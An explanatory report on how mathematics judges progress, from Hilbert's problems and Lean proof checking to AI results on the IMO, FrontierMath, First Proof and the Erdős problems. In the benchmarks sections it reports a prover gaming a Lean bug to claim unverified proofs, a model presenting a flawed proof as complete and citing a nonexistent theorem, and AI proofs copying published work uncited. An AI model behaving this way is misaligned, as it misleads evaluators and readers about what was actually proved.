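# How mathematics measures its progress, and what happens when AI passes the measure

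## How mathematics states its goals and rewards those who reach them

Mathematicians judge the progress of their subject partly by the problems they solve, and they state many of those problems publicly long before anyone can solve them. An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question with no known answer. Some open problems appear on famous lists, and some carry prize money. More recently, researchers have gathered open and solved problems into tests for AI systems.

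Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* recounts that AI systems began to solve some of the hardest problems mathematicians had set for one another from about the middle of May 2026. In September, a system built by OpenAI solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. What it means for a machine to reach such a goal depends on what the goal consists of, who decides that someone has reached it, and why mathematicians set it.

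### Proof, refereeing and credit

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but cannot yet prove. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Computers have confirmed it for an enormous range of numbers, but this doesn't prove it, because infinitely many remain unchecked. A single counterexample, an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, would disprove it.

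A positive answer requires a proof, a chain of logical steps that leads from accepted assumptions to the statement. For example, we can prove that the square of an odd number is odd. An odd number has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1 and is therefore also odd. This one line of algebra covers every odd number. A statement with a proof is called a theorem, and it remains one permanently.

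Mathematics has an unusually clear success criterion, the rule that decides whether a task counts as done. A proof either holds at every step or it doesn't, whereas a medical trial ends in a probability that later trials can overturn. Readers can check a proof without trusting the person or machine that produced it, and checking a proof tends to take far less work than finding one.

In practice, proofs are checked by people, who get tired. An author sends a paper to a journal, and the editor asks one or more specialists, called referees, to judge whether the argument is correct, new and important enough to publish. Refereeing a long paper can take years, and referees seldom verify every line.

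The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a talk in which Tao described what happens after a proof has been found and verified. Someone has to explain it well enough for others to follow. Then the community has to accept it, which for Tao means that other people value the result and want to use it. A few results finally reach the textbooks, where engineers and physicists get their mathematics. Tao thinks AI is already good at producing and verifying proofs, and that the difficulties begin with explaining them.

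By custom, credit goes to whoever first makes a proof public, a rule mathematicians call priority. This gives them a reason to publish quickly and to keep half-finished ideas to themselves, though on the whole they have shared such ideas freely. In *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) suspects that sharing was fairly safe because a rival needed so much effort to finish a proof, even with a full outline. Fast AI proofs remove that protection. Auffinger describes colleagues who will no longer post papers to the public preprint server, and trainees who rush papers out for fear that someone else will carry out a strategy already in print. These anecdotes come from a few weeks in one mathematician's circle, but the mechanism is plausible.

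### Hilbert's list

Nobody assigns mathematicians their problems. As a student, Tao imagined that "some sort of council of greybeards" handed them out, and he says in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes for 'Good' Mathematics?* that he was shocked to find there was none. Public lists of problems do some of what such a council might have done. The most influential list began as a lecture that the German mathematician David Hilbert gave to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900.

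In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) described what makes a problem good before turning to particular ones. It should be clear, ideally clear enough to explain to a stranger in the street. It should be hard enough to tempt people, yet "not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts". It should also be "a guide post on the mazy paths to hidden truths".

Mathematicians can judge in advance whether a problem is clear and roughly how difficult it is, but not whether it will turn out to be a guide post. Hilbert admitted that a problem's value depends on what science gains from it, which is often impossible to foresee. His own example was Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert called it a very special and apparently unimportant problem. Yet the attempt to prove it had led Ernst Kummer to invent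 ideal numbers, and with them a law of factorization that was central to number theory by 1900. The theorem itself was not proved until the 1990s, some 150 years after it had led to Kummer's work.

Hilbert was stricter about what counts as a solution. Its correctness must be provable in a finite number of steps from a finite number of exactly stated hypotheses. A proof that the task is impossible also counts, as with the ancient problem of squaring the circle. He was convinced that every definite problem must end in either an answer or a proof that no answer of the desired kind exists.

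Hilbert's lecture drew little attention. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, reports that Hilbert spoke in the section on bibliography and history, had time for only ten problems, and received two comments. In one, Giuseppe Peano said that colleagues of his had already essentially solved the second problem. The full list of twenty-three appeared soon afterwards in the proceedings of the Göttingen Academy, very likely without refereeing. Hilbert had forgotten to cite a recent result by his friend Adolf Hurwitz, so he apologized and added a paragraph to the next printing.

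The authority of Hilbert's list grew over the twentieth century. Grattan-Guinness notes that even a partial solution to a Hilbert problem has brought its author much prestige. Paul Cohen won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, in 1966 for work on the first problem, the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. His case also shows how a clear criterion can become hard to apply. Kurt Gödel and Cohen between them established that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, and mathematicians still disagree about whether this solves Hilbert's problem.

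Hilbert's list had large gaps. Applied mathematics hardly appears, and Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem of celestial mechanics are not on the list, though Hilbert's preamble uses both as model problems. Grattan-Guinness points out that several of the "problems" are really research programs. The twenty-third, for example, calls for further development of the calculus of variations, and one could call for the same in any branch. He concludes that the glamour of the selection "may have distorted priorities" in twentieth-century mathematics. This is hard to test because we can't see what mathematicians would have worked on without the list, but it plainly directed the work of many talented people, even though one man put it together quickly.

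### The four parts of a measure

Any measure of this kind has four parts: a task, a success criterion, a reward, and the value that the task was meant to bring. They usually occur together, so they are easy to mistake for one thing. Hilbert's third problem is small enough that we can examine each part separately.

Euclid proved that two triangular pyramids with equal bases and equal heights have equal volumes, but his proof needs a limiting process, a forerunner of calculus. Comparing areas of polygons does not require this, because any polygon can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into any other polygon of equal area. Carl Friedrich Gauss had complained in letters that solid geometry seemed to require more than this, and Hilbert suspected that it did.

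The task was to prove that cutting and reassembling cannot replace Euclid's limiting process. It had an exact success criterion, which was to specify two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) with equal bases and heights that nobody can cut into matching pieces, even after gluing matching pieces onto both.

Hilbert's student Max Dehn solved the problem within months. Dehn attached to every flat-faced solid a quantity that cutting cannot change. For each edge, take its length ℓ and the angle θ at which the two faces meet there, and add up over all the edges:

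D = Σ ℓ ⊗ θ

The sign ⊗ stands for a formal product, which keeps length and angle as a pair instead of multiplying them into one number. Any angle that is a rational multiple of 180° counts as zero. Cutting the solid doesn't change the total. A cut across an edge splits its length into two parts that add up to the old length, and a cut along an edge splits the angle in the same way. The cut also creates new edges, but the angles around a new edge add up to 180° if it lies on a face and to 360° if it lies inside the solid, so they contribute nothing. Two solids with different totals therefore cannot consist of the same pieces, and gluing identical pieces onto both doesn't change the difference between their totals.

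Two pyramids, P and Q, fit Hilbert's wording because they have equal bases and equal heights. The base of each is a right triangle whose two shorter sides have length 1. The fourth corner of P is at height 1 directly above the right angle, while the fourth corner of Q is at height 1 directly above one of the two sharp corners. In Q all the faces meet at 90°, 60° or 45°, so D is zero. P has three edges of length √2 where the faces meet at about 54.7°, an angle that is not a rational multiple of 180°, so D is not zero. Because the two values of D differ, no finite number of cuts will turn P into Q.

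Dehn's reward was reputation. He became the first person to solve a Hilbert problem, the work qualified him to teach at German universities, and the quantity D still bears his name. But in 1882 Władysław Kretkowski had set essentially the same question for a contest of the academy in Kraków, and Ludwik Birkenmajer had solved it by a different method. Birkenmajer never published his solution, and the manuscript was forgotten until historians found it. He had met the same criterion almost two decades before Dehn but got none of the credit, because priority goes to whoever publishes first.

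The hoped-for *value* was a better understanding of volume. Aigner and Ziegler (2018) explain in *Hilbert's third problem* that if such cutting had been possible, it would have given an elementary definition of volume that didn't rely on continuity. Dehn's answer ruled that out, which is worth knowing, and it also led to further work. In 1965 Jean-Pierre Sydler proved that two solids can be cut into one another exactly when both their volumes and their Dehn invariants agree, and the corresponding question in curved space is still open. The success criterion required none of this. The problem would still have counted as solved if Dehn had found a trick that worked for one pair of pyramids and taught nobody anything.

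People write down the criterion because they can check it, but the value is harder to define. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) holds that people ultimately want understanding from mathematics, and quotes the geometer William Thurston to the same effect. Referee reports have no separate entry for understanding.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, which is a proof written in a computer language. Most of the formal proofs in recent AI work are in Lean, which is both the language and the checking program. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, gives a one-line example in *Lean*. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so to prove that 3 is odd, the proof's author has to supply a k. If the author supplies 1, Lean calculates that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3 and accepts the proof. It rejects 2, because the sum comes to 5. For the theorem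 about squares, the author supplies 2k² + 2k, as on paper.

Long proofs work the same way on a larger scale. Authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of more than 200,000 theorems, and a small core program called the kernel checks the finished proof against fixed logical rules. These checks have helped even very good mathematicians. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems when he challenged others to formalize it in 2020. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized it with only minor corrections. Tao found a small gap in one of his published papers when Lean could not complete a step, and he added a footnote.

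If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and in the libraries it draws on. But an author can leave a hole in a proof with the placeholder command "sorry", or slip in an extra axiom, so Lean's reference manual advises readers to have Lean list every axiom the proof relies on. The manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources, in which it explicitly includes unreviewed AI output. This tool compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and can check the proof with several independently written kernels. Readers still have to make the mild assumptions that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works, and that no single bug affects all the kernels.

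A much larger problem is whether the statement is the right one. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, in the manual's words, "but not whether it is the intended statement". No kernel can test whether the statement a computer has checked agrees with the question mathematicians meant to ask, which this report calls statement match.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small a change can stop a formal statement from matching the theorem it is meant to express. A standard theorem of calculus is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, "compact" means bounded and including its end points, like the interval from 0 to 1.) One correct Lean version states that the set is not empty and that the function's value at some point x in the set is at least as large as its value at every other point. Without the condition that the set is not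 empty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no points. Swapping the order of two phrases, so that for every point y there is some x with a value at least as large, makes the statement trivial, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and the trivial one has a valid proof.

Other traps come from Lean's conventions. Dividing by zero gives zero in Lean, and 2 − 3 is also 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used Lean collections and their various versions, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a machine could certify a real defect, such as a false theorem or hypotheses that contradict each other. These figures don't give an error rate, because the same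 problem can appear in several versions and many warnings are false alarms. The checks also covered only mechanical faults. A statement free of those can still express the wrong question, and finding that out requires a reader who knows the mathematics. De Moura expects AI to write proofs and even draft formal statements, but still considers it a human's job to read the statement and confirm "yes, this is what I meant."

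### Benchmarks and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a stated scoring rule. People use it to compare solvers or track them over time. MiniF2F, one of the collections in that audit, has 488 problems at about high-school level. A problem counts as solved when Lean accepts a proof, and a system's score is the share of problems it solves.

Researchers wanted to know how well a system could reason about mathematics and didn't need the 488 proofs themselves. The score was a proxy, something measured in place of what one really wants to know because the two have usually gone together. A proxy can fail through saturation, when the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. This has happened to MiniF2F. AI systems now routinely solve over 99% of it, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper that introduces a much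 harder collection.

A proxy can also fail because people pursue it. Goodhart's law, from a 1975 article on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pushing a metric too hard makes further gains useless or harmful.

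There is already a small example in formal mathematics. Developers often train AI provers by rewarding them for every proof that passes the check. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had never verified a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Chinese AI system, to that bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and three proofs are not many, but the researchers expect provers trained this way to exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

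Solving an open problem is also a proxy for progress, and it can fail without anyone cheating. When only people solved famous problems, a solution nearly always came with someone who understood it and ideas that others could use, as Dehn's did. That need not be true of a machine that can produce a correct proof of 100,000 lines. Whether it is true has to be settled case by case, by examining what counted as success on each measure, how AI met that standard, what did not follow from the success, and what the people who maintain the measure did next.

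## Tests whose answers are already known: the Olympiad, FrontierMath and First Proof

A test is quick to mark when the answers are already known, so AI developers started with problems that people had solved before. As Skuse recounts in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, a benchmark called MATH appeared in 2021 with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The best models then scored 5%, and an average PhD student in computer science scored about 40%. By 2024, OpenAI's o1 model scored 94.8%. GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems for younger pupils, saturated in a little over two years. Developers needed a harder test, and the obvious candidate was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading school mathematics contest.

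### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for high-school students from more than 100 countries. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. They write full proofs, and markers score each one from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. A complete solution with a small slip might get 6, and a useful first step might get 1 or 2.

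Olympiad medals depend on how a contestant's score compares with the others. At most about half of the contestants receive a medal, and the organizers set the cut-offs to give gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1 to 2 to 3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold. The cut-offs vary with the difficulty of the problems, and a gold medal required 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

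In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six Olympiad problems. Their 28 points would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold, but they did not work under contest rules. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for its share. A year later experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, the cut-off for gold. They read and wrote ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. In July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100%, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores that year, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

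In people, IMO scores are an indication of research talent. Skuse notes that IMO prize winners are disproportionately likely to make important breakthroughs later, and that Tao won bronze, silver and gold at the ages of 10, 11 and 12. Nobody had established that the scores indicate research ability in the same way for software.

Even as a measure of contest skill, the marks become uninformative near the maximum score. Suppose, for simplicity, that a system solves each of the six problems independently with the same probability p, and that each proof earns either 7 points or none. The probability of a perfect paper is then p⁶.

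| Chance of solving each problem | Average score out of 42 | Chance of a perfect paper |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 25.6 | 5% |
| 80% | 33.6 | 26% |
| 90% | 37.8 | 53% |
| 99% | 41.6 | 94% |

A system that solves 90% of Olympiad problems fails ten times as often as one that solves 99%. If both took the same exam, there would be an even chance that both got a perfect 42, leaving no way to rank them. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 50 problems, or eight years of Olympiads.

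A system much weaker than its score suggests can also produce a perfect paper. One that solves only 61% of such problems would do so about once in twenty attempts. Companies also choose which results to announce. If five companies entered systems that each solve 80% of such problems, the chance of at least one perfect paper would be 78%, and the companies without one could leave their results unannounced.

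A perfect score doesn't show how far a system's ability exceeds the level of the contest. A system that can only just solve the hardest problem gets 42 points, and so does one that can settle research conjectures, because there is no harder seventh problem to separate them. Although the contest has saturated for machines, the organizers have little reason to add one. Their job is to rank teenagers, and the contest still does this well, with seven perfect papers out of 666.

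### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organization. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours and the hardest would take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

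If a problem appeared in a model's training data, the model could repeat the answer from memory, so Epoch AI has published only twelve of the 338 problems. But OpenAI, which funded the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to a subset of it.

Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, so that marking can be automatic. The model may reason and run Python code, using up to one million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). It then submits a few lines of code that return the answer. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. Epoch AI instructs the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation gets no points.

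A right answer therefore need not rest on a valid argument. In one textbook puzzle, a solver places n points on a circle, joins every pair with a straight line, and counts the regions inside the circle, assuming that no three lines cross at the same inner point. For one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A solver who guesses that the number keeps doubling will predict 32 regions for six points, but the true count is 31. Another solver might fit the simplest polynomial through the same five values, which happens to be the correct formula and gives the right answer for 100 points, 3,926,176. Neither solver has proved anything, but under FrontierMath's rule the second would earn the same point as someone with a proof. Large answers make blind guessing hopeless, but they protect less against extrapolation from small cases, which is easy for a model that can run code.

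The answer key can also be wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. It released a corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems repaired and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

This changes how to read the earlier scores. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of it. By the spring of 2026 the best score was 50%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and Skuse reports that the benchmark's makers expected it to saturate within a year or two. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, a solver who never made a mistake could have been sure of only about 67%, so GPT-5.4 Pro was much closer to the practical maximum than its score suggested.

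In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Each of these problems has now been solved at least once by some model, which is a weaker result than one model solving all of them in a single run. A model that solves any given problem on half of its attempts would score about 50% in one run through Tier 4's 43 problems, but after ten runs there would be a 96% chance that it had solved every problem at least once. The result is therefore little evidence of how reliable GPT-6 Astra is.

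Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into one index that is not capped at 100. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical version. Such an index can distinguish between strong systems as long as some of its benchmarks remain hard. Epoch AI has also built FrontierMath: Open Problems from questions that nobody had answered. On a similar test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved only 2 of 68 conjectures.

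### First Proof: two rounds in the first half of 2026

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses specialists instead of automatic marking to judge the proofs that AI systems write. Its problems come from the contributors' own research. The contributors have proved the results but not published them, so a system can't find the solutions online or remember them from training. The task resembles a common situation in research, in which someone needs a lemma, a smaller statement on the way to a larger theorem.

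The first round, in February 2026, was informal. Eleven mathematicians, including Fields medalist Martin Hairer, posted ten problems whose proofs ran to about five pages or less. They encrypted their own solutions and gave the public a week to solve the problems. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, solving around half of them by Skuse's account.

A more exact count was difficult. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also couldn't tell how much of the work was the AI's. Scientific American reports that some submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, and quotes the organizer Lauren Williams asking, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" OpenAI described its own attempt as having limited human supervision. siliconreckoner's *The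 Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful earlier.

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers ran every system themselves. They admitted only publicly available models and declined offers to test internal ones. Contributors supplied problems whose proofs took at most eight pages and needed a nonstandard idea. The candidates were first tried on several leading models, with half an hour for each, through a service that retains no data. Two were dropped because published work settled them almost immediately. These models solved none of the remaining ten problems.

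Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, split up the work and check the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

Thirty specialists refereed the proofs, with two or three on each. They did not know which system had written which proof, because the organizers had replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Referees could rate a proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings were passes. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without a second review. An editorial board then used the reports to reach one decision on each proof.

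| System | Built by | Proofs that passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zürich, Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil produced nothing on Problem 6 because OpenAI's service returned errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. A technical fault also damaged Momus's run. UCLA's harness, built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost 41 times as much as a single prompt to that model but solved the same five problems.

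Nature noted that no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. It concluded that the systems fell short of top mathematicians. Scientific American titled its article *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Both judgments were reasonable in June but out of date by October.

### What the referees could see

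ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 used a different approach from the human one. The problem concerns a string with both ends fixed. Random noise shakes it at every point and every instant, and it gets an extremely sharp upward push wherever its height is zero. An equilibrium is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that doesn't change over time. The problem was to determine whether the string can have more than one equilibrium, and it can't.

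The abruptness of the push makes this hard to prove. The contributors wrote that it rules out several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an added push. They instead used newer methods, which show, roughly, that the effect of the string's starting shape fades in the long run. ProofCouncil was able to apply Girsanov's theorem by first bounding the effect of the push with the stochastic sewing lemma, which the contributors had also used, but differently. The theorem then shows that any set of shapes with zero probability in the unpushed string's equilibrium also has zero probability for the pushed string at any given time. Uniqueness follows by standard arguments.

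All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and it contains a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human solution does. The contributors had spent four to five weeks on the problem, while ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also gave the correct answer, that there is at most one equilibrium, which would have earned credit on a test that marks only answers. It presented its proof as complete, but the proof cited a theorem that holds for almost every starting shape as though it held for all of them, which hid the main difficulty. The referees rejected the proof, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

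On Problem 3 the referees had to judge an answer that they could not have checked against a key. Suppose some weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the included total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. The property fails for p = 0.4, because with three equal weights the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two are included, and the chance of that is only 0.352. The contributors had only a partial answer. They could prove the property for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil did not find that connection, but it proved the property for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees thought the second family was new and passed the proof, so the problem counts as solved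 although the question is still partly open.

The grading was strict about correctness and lenient about nearly everything else. Three systems passed Problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a theorem about paper Möbius bands. ProofCouncil followed his proof line by line in places, even using the same labels T, B, D and H, but never cited the paper. The UCLA harness cited older work on the subject but not Schwartz's, an omission that one referee, evidently Schwartz, found "pretty shocking". Under the rules, a correct proof could not be graded lower than "minor revisions", however poor its citations. Abouzaid and colleagues say that such a text would have been plagiarism if a human had written it.

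The systems also tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush through the hard ones. None of them made substantial progress on Problem 4, which Larry Guth contributed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a published theorem by Guth that does not exist and derived the result from it.

### The third round

In the third round, in October 2026, First Proof's referees began scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Wrong proofs could now also lose marks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scale for correctness as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. If a right proof earns 1 point and a worthless one loses 1, a system gains on average only when it is right more than half the time, which gives it a reason to withhold doubtful proofs. Siege, a system from Anthropic,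 declined to submit proofs for five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right.

ProofCouncil, now using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. First Proof (2026) counts both scores as two higher than in June, which credits ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to the technical fault. Costs fell to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra on its own. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. MerLean, an academic harness that also used GPT-6 Astra, solved only four, so a harness can make a model worse as well as better, and a First Proof score measures the model and its software together.

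The separate marks confirmed the referees' complaints from June. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

The best score on First Proof was now close to the maximum, and ten problems are too few to measure success rates precisely. For a score of nine out of ten, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%, and for seven out of ten it runs from 35% to 93%. The rounds are also hard to compare, since each has new problems and the limit on the length of the human proofs rose from eight pages to twelve. The improvement since June is probably real, given the much lower cost and the better results on citation, but the two additional problems solved are a poor measure of its size.

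A score of zero, like a perfect score, doesn't show exactly how capable a system is. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 (which anyone can download and run), solved no problems, at a cost of about $2,000. We can't tell from the score alone whether it came close. But the referees had read its proofs, and they judged it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. In the fourth round, in January 2027, First Proof will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

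Even a perfect score would leave a large part of research untested. Abouzaid and colleagues consider discovering good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

### What marking by experts costs

In June the thirty referees met for two days at Harvard to grade 39 proofs, which works out to about one and a half working days of a specialist's time per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its proofs for about $12 each. Checking was far more expensive than producing the proofs, even though proofs are supposed to be easier to check than to find. Checking also took judgment. The referees of ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, and spent a long time trying to fill the gap in the proof themselves.

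Supplying the problems also takes effort, because each can be used only once. Problem 7 took its contributors a few hours, but Problem 6 came out of four to five months of serious effort. Contributors to the second round also had to promise not to work for AI companies from March to September. First Proof pays its referees modestly and relies on foundations, public funders and unrestricted donations, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests.

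Developers can still use the published problems, but without the referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a system called Ansatz, which its developers evaluated on the third round's problems. A language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers, and the paper warns that these grades are not reviews of the proofs. This kind of grading would have passed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's faulty proof about the string.

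## The Erdős problems: a list of questions used as a scoreboard

A system that passes a test with known answers has only done what people have already done. To find out whether AI could go further, developers needed questions that nobody had answered. They found many on a website that one mathematician had built for his own use, which collects the problems of Paul Erdős.

### Erdős and his prizes

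Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who lived out of a suitcase for years at a time, traveling from one group of collaborators to the next. He published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, mostly in number theory and in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections of things. He often attached a cash prize, which he paid himself. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult. Erdős died in 1996, but a foundation in Iowa has promised to pay what he offered.

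The prizes were one expert's ratings, set before anyone knew the answers. They are rough because a single sum had to express both importance and difficulty. When Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, picked the most interesting and difficult open problems for the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, he included many with no prize and left out some with large ones.

### Bloom's website

Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, works where number theory and combinatorics meet. He found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in early 2023 he began a list. Partial collections already existed, such as *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a university site that grew out of a 1998 survey and covers only graph theory. Bloom put his list online so he could reach it from anywhere, and used ChatGPT to write the code. He hoped modern techniques would resolve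 the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to mark the limits of what mathematicians know.

Erdős stated some problems loosely, so Bloom had to decide which version was most sensible. The answer can depend on that choice. Problem 741 concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. As we count higher, this share may settle down to one value or keep swinging between a lower and an upper value, called the lower and upper densities. An AI system later disproved one part of the problem for densities that settle down and proved it for upper densities. That part is still open for lower densities, though the site now marks the problem as solved.

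On the site, "open" meant that Bloom knew of no solution, and he states there that he may not know the relevant literature. By February 2026 other people could update a problem's status through a public wiki, but Bloom told the Lean community (2026) that he still set by hand whether the site showed it as open or solved.

Between January 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, or five to six a month. Some of those solutions were years old, and the change only meant that someone had rediscovered or checked them. The figure is still a useful baseline, because AI could do little research mathematics of its own then.

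In August 2025 Bloom added a comment section, and amateurs began to work there alongside professionals. One amateur, Wouter van Doorn, worked in customer support. That November Terence Tao objected to an argument van Doorn had posted, and van Doorn convinced him that it was correct.

### Old solutions and new ones

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers, which he had not known about, that solved the problems. A month later, OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately described the result as locating previously published solutions. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who wrote that part of the paper, explain that solutions to Erdős's problems are often as scattered as the problems themselves, so it can be very hard to tell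 whether a problem is open or was solved decades ago. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) deals with problem 707, which someone had solved before Erdős posed it.

Finding these papers let Bloom correct his list. But it showed that GPT-5 could search the literature, which is a different ability from solving problems.

Two hobbyists in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made the same mistake that winter. They were giving batches of problems to GPT-5.2, and on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, calling it the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. A proof checker such as Lean could not have caught the mistake, because a correct proof may not be new.

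By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument, and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof. Barreto told Quanta Magazine that the model made little progress on a problem it identified as open, so they learned to prompt it to treat the problem as easier than it was. Price then asked a fresh copy of the chatbot to check the solution, repeating this until the argument seemed to hold. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the results himself.

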